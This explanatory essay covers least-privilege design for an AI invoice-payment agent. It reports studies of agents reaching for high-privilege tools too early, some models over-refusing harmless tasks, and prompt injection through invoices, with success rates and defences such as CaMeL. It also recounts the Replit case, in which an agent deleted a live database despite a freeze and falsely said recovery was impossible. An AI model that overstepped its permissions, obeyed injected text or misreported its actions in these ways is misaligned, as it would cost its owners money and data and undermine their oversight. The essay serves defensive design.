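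Suppose the agent tries to change an employee's manager with the tool that edits that field, and the tool returns a temporary maintenance error. If the agent calls the tool again, the change goes through with the usual validation, notifications and audit log. If it writes to the database instead, the employee has the same new manager, but the change skips the validation and the workflow that normally follows. Someone who only looks at the result wouldn't notice the difference.

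Across all the tasks, the labels helped Qwen3.5-397B the most.

| What Qwen3.5-397B got | Used a high-privilege tool before trying all standard ones | Used a high-privilege tool at any point | Finished with standard tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
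| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone cut the first column by half, or 19.3 percentage points, but barely changed the second. The agent mostly tried each of the three standard tools once, got an error each time, and then used a high-privilege tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it more often called a standard tool a second time, which worked. The share of tasks it finished using only standard tools rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, the best result for any model that used high-privilege tools often.

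ToolPrivBench doesn't count the use of a high-privilege tool once the agent has tried every standard tool, even though each standard tool would have worked on a second call. In the follow-up, Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool before that point in 18.0% of tasks and at any point in 87.3%. The corresponding figures were 5.7% and 16.0% for GPT-5.2, and 1.5% and 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model can therefore score low on ToolPrivBench even if it nearly always ends up using a high-privilege tool.

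Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of the tasks without extra help, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then gave up and reported the failure to the user. For a payment, this is a fairly good way to fail, since the supplier waits a day and nobody has bypassed the manager. But a finance department that gets such reports every morning may start looking for a less cautious agent.

When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the cost labels with random numbers, in a smaller test on two models, most of the labels' effect remained. That makes labels more practical, because a company doesn't need to get every one right. But a model can also follow a wrong label, so anyone who can edit the tool descriptions may be able to steer the agent toward a powerful tool.

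All these rates depend a good deal on the set-up. Yang and colleagues reported 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while the follow-up found 12.9% for the same model on the same tasks, partly because its version of the model often called tools that didn't exist. Both studies used simulated tools with scripted errors, and the follow-up ran each condition only once. The large models ranked in nearly the same order in both studies, which gives more confidence in the ranking than in any single percentage.

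### Vague requests and convenient tools

The tasks in ToolPrivBench are fairly clear about what the user wants, but real requests often aren't. An employee who wants one overdue invoice paid may tell the agent to "sort out Acme's invoices", which could mean anything from paying one to reopening last year's.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests of varying clarity in email, online shopping and file management. Each model worked with skills, which are written guides to one kind of task, including its limits and the tools an agent may use. In the first part of the test, the model reads a request and picks one of 20 skills. It should pick the least privileged one that is sufficient for the request. In the second part, the model gets the right skill, including the full text of its limits, and picks tools from the whole inventory.

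The models picked a skill with too much privilege, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5% to 52.7% of requests. The rate was 3.3% to 16.7% on clear requests and 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording implied a broader scope than the task needed. In the second part, the failure rates were 45.2% to 66.6% overall, and 75.0% to 97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details from the model. For example, an agent can use a tool that searches all folders without knowing which folder the file is in.

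These rates are much higher than ToolPrivBench's, partly because FORTIS is stricter. In its second part, a model fails if it picks even one tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless one. The models also only chose skills and tools, without running them, and at least in the first part they weren't told to prefer lower privilege. So GPT-5.5's 62.5% in the second part doesn't mean that it would do something dangerous in most tasks. That figure also includes 14.6 percentage points of answers that were empty or unreadable.

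Li and colleagues conclude that the models almost never fail by being too cautious, but this is partly because their failure rate excludes answers with too few tools or too little privilege. Every answer gets one of four labels, so subtracting the exact matches and the failures gives the share of these excluded answers. In the second part, that share is between 17% and 29%, depending on the model. The models therefore did sometimes choose too little, though less often than they chose too much.

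Coding agents also cross boundaries when their instructions are incomplete. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which covered five combinations of agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. When information was missing, the agents mostly guessed rather than failed, and hints about how much damage an action could do barely made them less likely to act.

Some of the tested models are out of date. ToolPrivBench tested GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, while FORTIS tested their successors, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels but tested Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well do better, but progress hasn't been steady so far. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting of FORTIS, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better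 overall than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

### Training for restraint

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily make it careful with powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, a training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks. It cut the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In Ministral-8B, another small model, over-privileged use fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense, because tasks like enrolling a student or paying an invoice aren't harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse them.

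Training a model directly to avoid unneeded privilege works better. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on separate tasks of the same kind, rewarding it for finishing with standard tools and penalising it for turning to powerful ones too soon. It then turned to powerful tools too soon in 27.0% of test tasks, down from 64.9%, and its scores on general tests changed little.

Tu and Tu trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, in an environment that actually executed its commands in isolated containers. The share of runs in which the model finished the task but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share it finished safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run reached 97.63% and the other two reached about 86%. Tu and Tu describe the training as an additional layer that doesn't replace permission checks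 outside the model.

### Asking the model to write the permissions

The engineer can't predict the agent's steps, so she might ask a model to read the task, look at the systems involved, and write a list of permissions before the agent starts.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this idea with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, the model writes a policy that says which files the agent may read, change or execute. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions, and programs test whether the agent can finish the task under the model's policy and whether an attack on it would succeed.

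In tests, leading models often left out permissions the task needed and also granted ones it didn't need, including some to sensitive files. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous in general therefore wouldn't help much. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites this finding to support its argument that authority isn't a single quantity that can be raised or lowered. Giving the models more time to reason didn't fix the problem. Each became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, with some writing broad policies that exposed too much and others writing tight ones that broke the task.

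Splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first simulates the task from start to finish and lists everything it might need, then checks whether each entry has a reason and whether it is sensitive. On models that tended to be too strict, this improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%, and it made attacks less successful on every model tested.

Whoever writes the list, only a missing permission causes an error, so the company could still overlook a needless "supplier edit".

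## Reading and paying under one identity

Anyone who knows the company's invoice address can send a PDF that the invoice pipeline will open. If the pipeline can only read, a false invoice might put a wrong number in a report. But if the same identity can also release payments, whoever wrote the PDF has some influence over where the money goes, even though the company never gave that person any permissions.

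### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. The statistics file was in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files there.

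SYSX also contained the billing file. A customer learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the name of the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

Tymshare had given the compiler the right to write in SYSX, for the statistics, and the customer who ran it had lent it his own rights, for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open a file, it had no way to specify which of these rights it was using. It would have helped to check whether the customer, who had picked the file, could write to it himself. A stricter check of the compiler's identity wouldn't have prevented the problem, because it was the real compiler and did have the licence.

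Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fell short. The compiler could refuse to write output to any file in SYSX, but some people might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two.

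Hardy's answer is a capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

He also points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when written, but became wrong when Tymshare later gave the compiler the licence. The company's invoice reader was likewise harmless until the engineer added "payment release" to its account.

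### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose the company has paid Acme for years, and an invoice arrives with Acme's logo, a real order number and an unfamiliar account number. Acme may have changed banks, or a thief may have got into Acme's email and put his own account number on a genuine invoice. The account number is like Hardy's file name, because an outsider chose it and the company's identity has the authority to act on it. The bank confirms that the identity is authorized to release payments.

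A fixed script follows its rules no matter what the thief writes on the invoice. If it always takes the account number from the supplier list, it pays Acme's old account. If it accepts a new account number whenever the supplier's name and the order number match, it pays the thief every time until somebody changes the rule. That's a bad rule, but an engineer can read it and test it with a false invoice of her own.

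An AI agent gets the invoice as text, along with the company's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that language models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from, because they process everything as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. He coined the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

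The thief can therefore either give the agent false data, such as the account number, and let it do its normal job, or include text that the agent may treat as an instruction from the company. In the second case, the agent may do things that were never part of its job, such as releasing the payment without waiting for the manager, or using the "supplier edit" permission that the engineer added for unusual invoices. If it changes Acme's account number in the supplier list, every later payment to Acme also goes to the thief, even when the invoice is genuine.

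He needs no password or key for any of this.

### How often injections succeed

The usual measure is the share of attacks that get an agent to take a harmful action, and it depends heavily on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, operating a computer through its screen, and using tools for work in areas such as finance. Participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real thief usually lacks. But most scenarios also required the agent's final reply to conceal the attack, so an attempt that left a trace in the reply counted as a failure even if it moved the money.

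Developers publish some results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. VentureBeat reported the figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the later card for Opus 5. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran a fixed set of attacks on teams of agents, using an adapted version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks.

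| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition, per attempt | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition, per attempt | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards, 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same with safeguards, within 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
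| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Fixed attacks on a team of agents | 1.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Fixed attacks on a team of agents | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed attacks on a team of agents | 36.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

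The newer models mostly do much better. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. But an agent's environment can matter as much as its model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, and the table shows its results when operating a screen.

The number of attempts matters too, because sending another invoice costs a thief almost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 false invoices would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 17.8% chance per attempt would make success within 200 attempts practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Some of the tested situations therefore probably resist the attack however often somebody repeats it. Still, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection to a company that receives thousands of invoices.

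Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger attacks adapted to the model could still work. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison summarises a study of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Fable 5 had a low rate, but it also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks.

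Developers are hard to compare because they publish different things. According to a VentureBeat comparison of 2026 safety documents, Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for four kinds of agent work with Opus 4.8, OpenAI for one with GPT-5.5, and Google for none with its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since published results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made directly in the chat and higher rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content, which is how an invoice would arrive.

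### Two rules for combining rights

Nobody can promise that a model will ignore an injection, so Willison advises against giving it all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with all three to find private data and send it out. Email access alone can provide the first two, because the mailbox holds the company's correspondence and anyone can write to it.

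The invoice agent has the whole trifecta once it can send email. It may have it even without that permission, because a bank transfer usually includes a short message to the payee, with room for a few account numbers.

But the trifecta is about stolen data, and the company is mainly worried about stolen money. An agent that sees only invoices, none of them confidential, lacks the first element of the trifecta, but if it can pay those invoices, it can still pay a thief. Willison acknowledged this gap in November 2025, when he welcomed a rule from Meta that covers more kinds of harm.

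Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent may have: it can (A) process untrustworthy inputs, (B) have access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change state or communicate externally. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session. If it needs all three, it shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

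The invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads strangers' PDFs (A), uses the bank (B) and moves money (C). The rule therefore covers a case that the trifecta can miss. If the company removes B or C, the agent can't pay. To remove A, the company could accept invoices only from known senders, but a thief who has broken into Acme's email could still send one from a known address. The practical choice for a single agent is human supervision, though Meta warns that a person may confirm a warning without reading it.

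Willison himself later objected, in a Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram of the rule marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and changes things can do harm without access to sensitive systems. In the invoice pipeline, an agent might read invoices and write a list of proposed payments to an ordinary shared file. The file isn't sensitive and the agent can't reach the bank. But if another program pays everything on the list each evening, the agent still has authority over the payments, much like the step 3 identity that could send €499 without permission to release anything.

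Neither rule deals with accidental errors. Suppose a German supplier bills the company for "1.250,00" euros, meaning €1,250, and the agent drops the punctuation and pays €125,000. There is no attacker and the supplier is a trusted sender, so an agent that only accepts trusted senders would satisfy the Rule of Two and still make the same payment. Meta says that the rule isn't sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. OpenAI's guidance for companies that use agents sets a broader standard, requiring authorisation controls to keep working whether an agent is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing something its owner doesn't want).

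### Keeping the reader away from the money

A better design for the pipeline gives reading and paying to different identities and restricts what can pass between them. It could work like this:

1. The reader, an AI agent with "mailbox read" and no other permission, opens the invoice and fills in a form with the supplier number, order number, invoice number, amount, currency and due date. Each field accepts only one type of value, so the amount has to be a number and the due date has to be a date.
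2. An ordinary program with no language model checks the form. The supplier and the order must exist, the company must not have paid that invoice number before, and the amount can't exceed what is still open on the order.
3. The payer, a separate identity, looks up the supplier number in the supplier list and takes the account number from there. It never sees the invoice.
4. If the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the list, the reader sets a yes/no field. The payment then waits until an employee has called Acme, using the phone number in the company's own records.

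The thief can still put an injection in his invoice, and the reader may well follow it. But the reader has no tool for making payments and can't put a sentence in a number field, so the worst it can do is fill in the form wrongly. Suppose Acme's invoice is for €6,200 and its order has €8,000 open. An injection could raise the amount to €8,000, but the extra €1,800 would go to Acme, so the thief would gain nothing unless he worked there.

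The same checks also stop many honest mistakes. The €125,000 payment would fail at step 2 unless the company had a very large order open with that supplier. A smaller misreading could still get through.

Small changes can undo the separation between reader and payer. If somebody adds a free-text "notes" field and the payer also runs on a language model, a thief can use the field to send instructions to the payer. For the same reason, the reader should identify the supplier by a number from a fixed list rather than by name, which is free text. If the reader gets the "supplier edit" permission, it can change the account number that the payer looks up.

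Payments now go to the accounts on the supplier list, so a thief would do better to target whoever maintains it. He could write to that person, posing as Acme, and ask for a change of account. The separation doesn't stop this old fraud, but it lets the company focus its defenses on changes to the list.

The company also gives up some of the benefit it bought the agent for. A person has to handle new suppliers, changed accounts and invoices with no order number, which the old script couldn't handle either.

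### CaMeL

The form works because the company knows beforehand what an invoice payment involves. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar separation to tasks that nobody has planned in advance. Willison, who had proposed an earlier version of the idea, wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress on prompt injection in two and a half years, but that this paper was an exception.

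CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out, but never sees the documents. A quarantined model reads the documents and extracts values from them, but can't call any tools. For an invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_email("latest invoice from Acme")
fields  = quarantined_model(invoice, "order number, amount")
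account = supplier_list("Acme")
pay(account, fields.amount)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before anything opens the invoice, so text in the invoice can't add a fifth. Fixing the lines in advance doesn't protect the values they use. If the program had taken the account number from the invoice, the thief's number would have gone into the payment without changing any line.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, as the follow-up paper *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what this can catch. The company's policy could require that the account number come from the supplier list. It couldn't block every value that comes from an invoice, because the amount also comes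 from the invoice and no invoice would get paid.

The 2025 evaluation used AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that nearly all the attacks were eliminated with comparable task performance. Later tests have found a larger drop in task performance.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs on GPT-5.2 and 34 on MiMo-v2.5. With them on, it completed 18 (37.5%) on each model. The sample is small and the margins of error are over 20 points, but the drop is large and appears with both models. CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished with policies on.

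Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies, applying it to each agent in teams that attempted 112 industrial-maintenance tasks. The share of completed tasks still fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If the email contains a credit note as well as an invoice, an ordinary agent can adjust, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths already in its program. Stronger models presumably lose less because they write programs that cover more of the possible cases.

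*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly written attack cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% could be a single successful attack. None of the older attacks that the paper selected from existing benchmarks succeeded, even with no defence.

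PromptArmor's tradeoff looks much better for a weekly summary of sales emails. For payments, the company might prefer an agent that completes only 27.5% of its tasks to one that lets three times as many attacks through, though a finance department wouldn't accept that completion rate for long. The fixed form avoids much of this problem for ordinary invoices, because the company designs the steps once and doesn't need a model to plan them each time.

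CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, all with CaMeL, in which one queried a database, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The messaging agent therefore followed an injection in the text and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. An invoice reader that pastes part of an invoice into its request to a paying agent would create the same vulnerability.

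Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completed work by another 3.2 points on average.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks its labels. For instance, if a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL can treat the result as trusted. They built an agent, Randori, on a programming language whose label tracking they proved correct. On GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its protection on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. This is partly due to endorsement, which lets the program declare, before it reads any data, that it will trust a particular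 value from an untrusted source.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both in the same case. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The 2025 CaMeL paper counted this case as outside what its design should prevent. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but also can't pay a genuine bill from a file.

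A thief who emails a fake invoice from Acme, a supplier, is requesting almost exactly what the company asks of its invoice agent every day. A label can show that an account number came from an emailed PDF, but the real Acme sends its invoices that way too. To tell a real invoice from a fake one, the pipeline has to compare it with something the thief couldn't have written, such as the supplier list or the open order.

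## Paying and recording under one identity

Step 6, which compares the ledger with the bank's statement, is the company's last chance to notice a wrong payment after the money has left. In the manual company, a clerk created the payment and a bookkeeper posted it, so a mistake by either usually made the ledger and the statement differ. The service identity does both jobs, so if it misreads an invoice, it can put the same mistake into the payment and the ledger.

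### Why the two records agree

Suppose the company buys from two unrelated firms, Becker Logistics and Becker Labs. An invoice for €3,400 arrives from Becker Logistics, but the agent picks the supplier number of Becker Labs, which has a large open order. Step 3 looks up the bank account of Becker Labs, step 4 releases the money, and step 5 posts a payment of €3,400 to Becker Labs. At step 6, the ledger and the bank statement show the same payee and the same amount, so the payment passes the check.

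Although the bank wrote its statement independently, it took the payee and the amount from the instruction the pipeline sent. The statement is good evidence of where the money went, but not of whether the instruction was correct.

Reconciliation still finds problems that affect only one of the two records, such as a payment that the program sent just before a crash and never posted, or a ledger entry that somebody changed afterwards.

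Let $m$ be the share of payments that go to the wrong payee, and $s$ the chance that the ledger then shows the same wrong payee. The share of payments that are wrong and still pass reconciliation is $m \times s$. In the manual company, a bookkeeper who reads the invoice himself will occasionally confuse the two Beckers as well, so $s$ might be a few per cent. When a program reads the invoice once and uses the result for both the payment and the ledger entry, $s$ is 100%, and reconciliation finds none of these errors.

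Engineers use a database transaction to keep payments and ledger entries together, but it guarantees that the two records agree even when both are wrong.

Giving payment and posting to different identities doesn't lower $s$ if both take the supplier number from the same form. Having the same model read the invoice twice may not help much either, since two similar names or a smudged digit could easily cause an error both times. The company needs a second source of information to check against. It can then catch many honest mistakes even if one identity does both jobs, though a thief who controls that identity can still approve whatever he likes.

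### Comparing payments with outside records

Suppose the company makes 1,000 payments a month and 5 go to the wrong payee because the agent misread the invoice. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The company could compare the ledger with the payment file, the list of instructions the pipeline sent to the bank. Or it could compare the ledger with its orders and with supplier statements, which list the invoices each supplier considers paid. Suppose this second comparison catches 90% of the wrong payments.

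| Ledger compared with | Wrong payments found per month | Left per month | Left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment file | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Orders and supplier statements | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

The supplier statement helps because Becker Logistics knows it hasn't been paid. Its statement still lists the €3,400 as open, whatever the company's ledger shows.

The 0.5 is a monthly average. If each of the five wrong payments independently has a 10% chance of going undetected, all five get caught in $0.9^5$, or 59%, of months, and at least one goes undetected in the other 41%.

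The better check also takes more work. Some statements will disagree with the ledger only because the supplier printed them before the money arrived. If that happens with 5% of the 995 correct payments, somebody has to look into about 54 differences a month, of which 4 or 5 are real errors. Statements also tend to arrive at the end of the month, so Becker Labs may have had the money for weeks by then. Unlike a thief, it will probably give the money back.

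The 90% figure applies to mistakes, which happen regardless of what the company checks. A thief who knows the check can avoid it, for example by inventing a supplier, so that no real supplier is left unpaid and complains. The company would then have to notice that it never ordered anything from this supplier, and a thief who can also write orders can create one to match the payment.

### Dixon, Illinois

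Rita Crundwell became comptroller and treasurer of Dixon, Illinois, in 1983. *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, a U.S. Department of Justice press release based on her guilty plea and sentencing documents, reports that she stole $53.7 million, or about $3,400 for each of the city's 15,733 residents.

In December 1990, she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She could move money between the city's real accounts and write cheques on them, and she produced documents that the auditors relied on. She therefore had both payment and record rights. The amount she took each year grew from about $181,000 in 1991 to $5.8 million in 2008.

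On 8 September 2009, for example, she wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and deposited them in a third. She then wrote a cheque for $350,000 from that account, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. To explain the payment, she created a fake invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. The same day, she moved $225,000 to her horse-breeding business to cover the purchase of a horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

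Crundwell created 159 such invoices over the years to show the auditors. An auditor who compared the $350,000 cheque with its invoice would have found that they agreed, because she had written both. At budget meetings, she blamed the missing money on the economy and late payments from the state.

The bank statements for the secret account were an independent record of the theft the whole time. But Crundwell collected the city's mail, and when she was away, a relative or a colleague set her mail aside. In 2011, she took 12 weeks of unpaid leave in addition to her four weeks of paid holiday. The employee who covered for her asked for all of the city's bank statements, found the account, and told the mayor, who had never heard of it. The mayor went to the authorities that autumn, almost 21 years after Crundwell opened the account, and she was arrested in April 2012.

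An honest record from the bank wasn't enough, because the thief controlled who saw it. The invoice pipeline would have the same weakness if the service identity downloaded the bank statement and forwarded it to the controller. The controller should get the statement directly from the bank, with a login that the pipeline can't use. Asking the bank for a list of all the company's accounts also helps, since a statement for one account doesn't show whether others exist.

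### Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, intruders tried to steal close to $1 billion from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and succeeded in taking about $81 million. An FBI affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice describes the theft in detail, though its claims are sworn allegations rather than court findings.

According to the affidavit, the intruders got into the computers that connected Bangladesh Bank to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. They sent messages that appeared to come from the bank itself, telling the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out money from its dollar account. The bank's SWIFT system also kept local copies of its messages, so the intruders were able to delete the bank's own records of the payments they had ordered.

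The intruders had been in the bank's network since at least March 2015, but the theft took only days. Insurance Journal (2016) describes how the bank discovered it, drawing on a police complaint by Zubair Bin Huda, a joint director. The system normally printed confirmations overnight. On the morning of Friday 5 February, Huda found the printer tray empty and couldn't print them manually either. He assumed this was an ordinary fault, and since Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh, he left before noon.

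His team got the messages printed on Saturday. They included queries from the New York Fed about 46 payment orders, and Bangladesh Bank's own system had no debit confirmation for any of them. The intruders could delete records in Dhaka, but the New York Fed had its own record of the orders. Huda realized from the mismatch between the two banks' records that this was more than a printer problem.

By then, it was the weekend in New York too. Bangladesh Bank sent a stop order by email and fax, but couldn't reach anyone there by phone. Four transfers worth $81 million had gone to a bank in the Philippines and a fifth, worth $20 million, to one in Sri Lanka. The transfer's size and a typo in the recipient's name made the Sri Lankan bank suspicious, and it returned the money. The Philippine accounts had $68,305 left when the bank put them on hold. The central bank's lawsuit over the theft was still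 going ten years later, when a New York judge ruled on which documents to seal (Masley, 2026, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*).

The bank found this theft in about two days, whereas Dixon took almost 21 years, partly because the New York Fed had to carry out the orders and could question them. In Dixon, Crundwell put the State of Illinois's name on her invoices, but the state had no part in the payments and no reason to question them. Even two days was too slow to save the $81 million, so an independent record is a poor substitute for a second approval before the money leaves.

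### A false report that nobody designed

Crundwell and the intruders knew what they had done and tried to hide it. An AI agent that both acts and reports on its actions can also give a false account, but the reason is often much less clear.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's live database on about the ninth day. The database contained records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent could still change the live data because Replit used the same database for testing.

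Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, so Lemkin and the company agree on what the agent did.

The agent misreported the damage. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, wouldn't work and that it had "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack, Masad said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click.

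SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but it also gives a more innocent explanation for the false claim about recovery: the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or hadn't known about the recovery options. The claim also made the damage look worse than it was, so concealment seems an unlikely motive for it.

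When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had ignored his instructions and had "panicked", SFist (2025) reported. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause because it came from the same model that had just been wrong about the backups. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened. Lemkin's and Masad's statements establish the deletion and the false report, but not an intention to deceive.

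The difference between fraud and error matters when a company chooses its checks. Crundwell made each false invoice to satisfy an auditor, so looking at more invoices would only have turned up more made to pass inspection. An agent that is simply wrong hasn't prepared for any particular check, so almost any independent one may expose the error. Lemkin only had to try the rollback to find that his agent was wrong. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's report.

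The Stack criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. The criticism is fair up to a point, but a finance department can easily end up in his position without chatting to an agent. Suppose the invoice agent adds the note "matched to order 4471" to a ledger entry. A language model can write that note without opening the order, so somebody has to open order 4471 to check it. A controller who accepts the note because it is in the ledger is relying on the agent's word, as Lemkin did.

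### One name for every action

Once the company knows that a payment was wrong, it has to find out why. Suppose the pipeline pays Acme €6,200 at two in the morning, and the manager says that he never approved it. The bank's log might contain this line:

```
02:14:07  svc-invoices  payment.release  EUR 6,200  Acme  OK
```

The line is accurate, and "svc-invoices" is the service identity that the whole pipeline uses. But the log doesn't show which step of the pipeline released the payment, which employee (if any) had asked for it, or what instruction the agent was following. The same line would appear in all of these cases:

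| What happened | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| A bug in step 3 released the payment | Fix the code |
| A clerk asked the agent to hurry Acme's payment | Talk to the clerk |
| The agent followed an instruction hidden in an invoice | Isolate the invoice and check every later payment |
| A thief used a copy of the credential | Revoke the credential immediately |

If the company wrongly guesses that the cause is a bug and spends two days looking for it, a thief who has the credential can keep paying himself during that time.

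In the manual company, the log would name the manager or the clerk, so an investigator would know whom to question first. The name isn't proof, since people share passwords and thieves steal them. The log can also make someone a less likely suspect, such as a clerk whose account did nothing that night. With a shared identity, everyone who can give the agent instructions remains under some suspicion.

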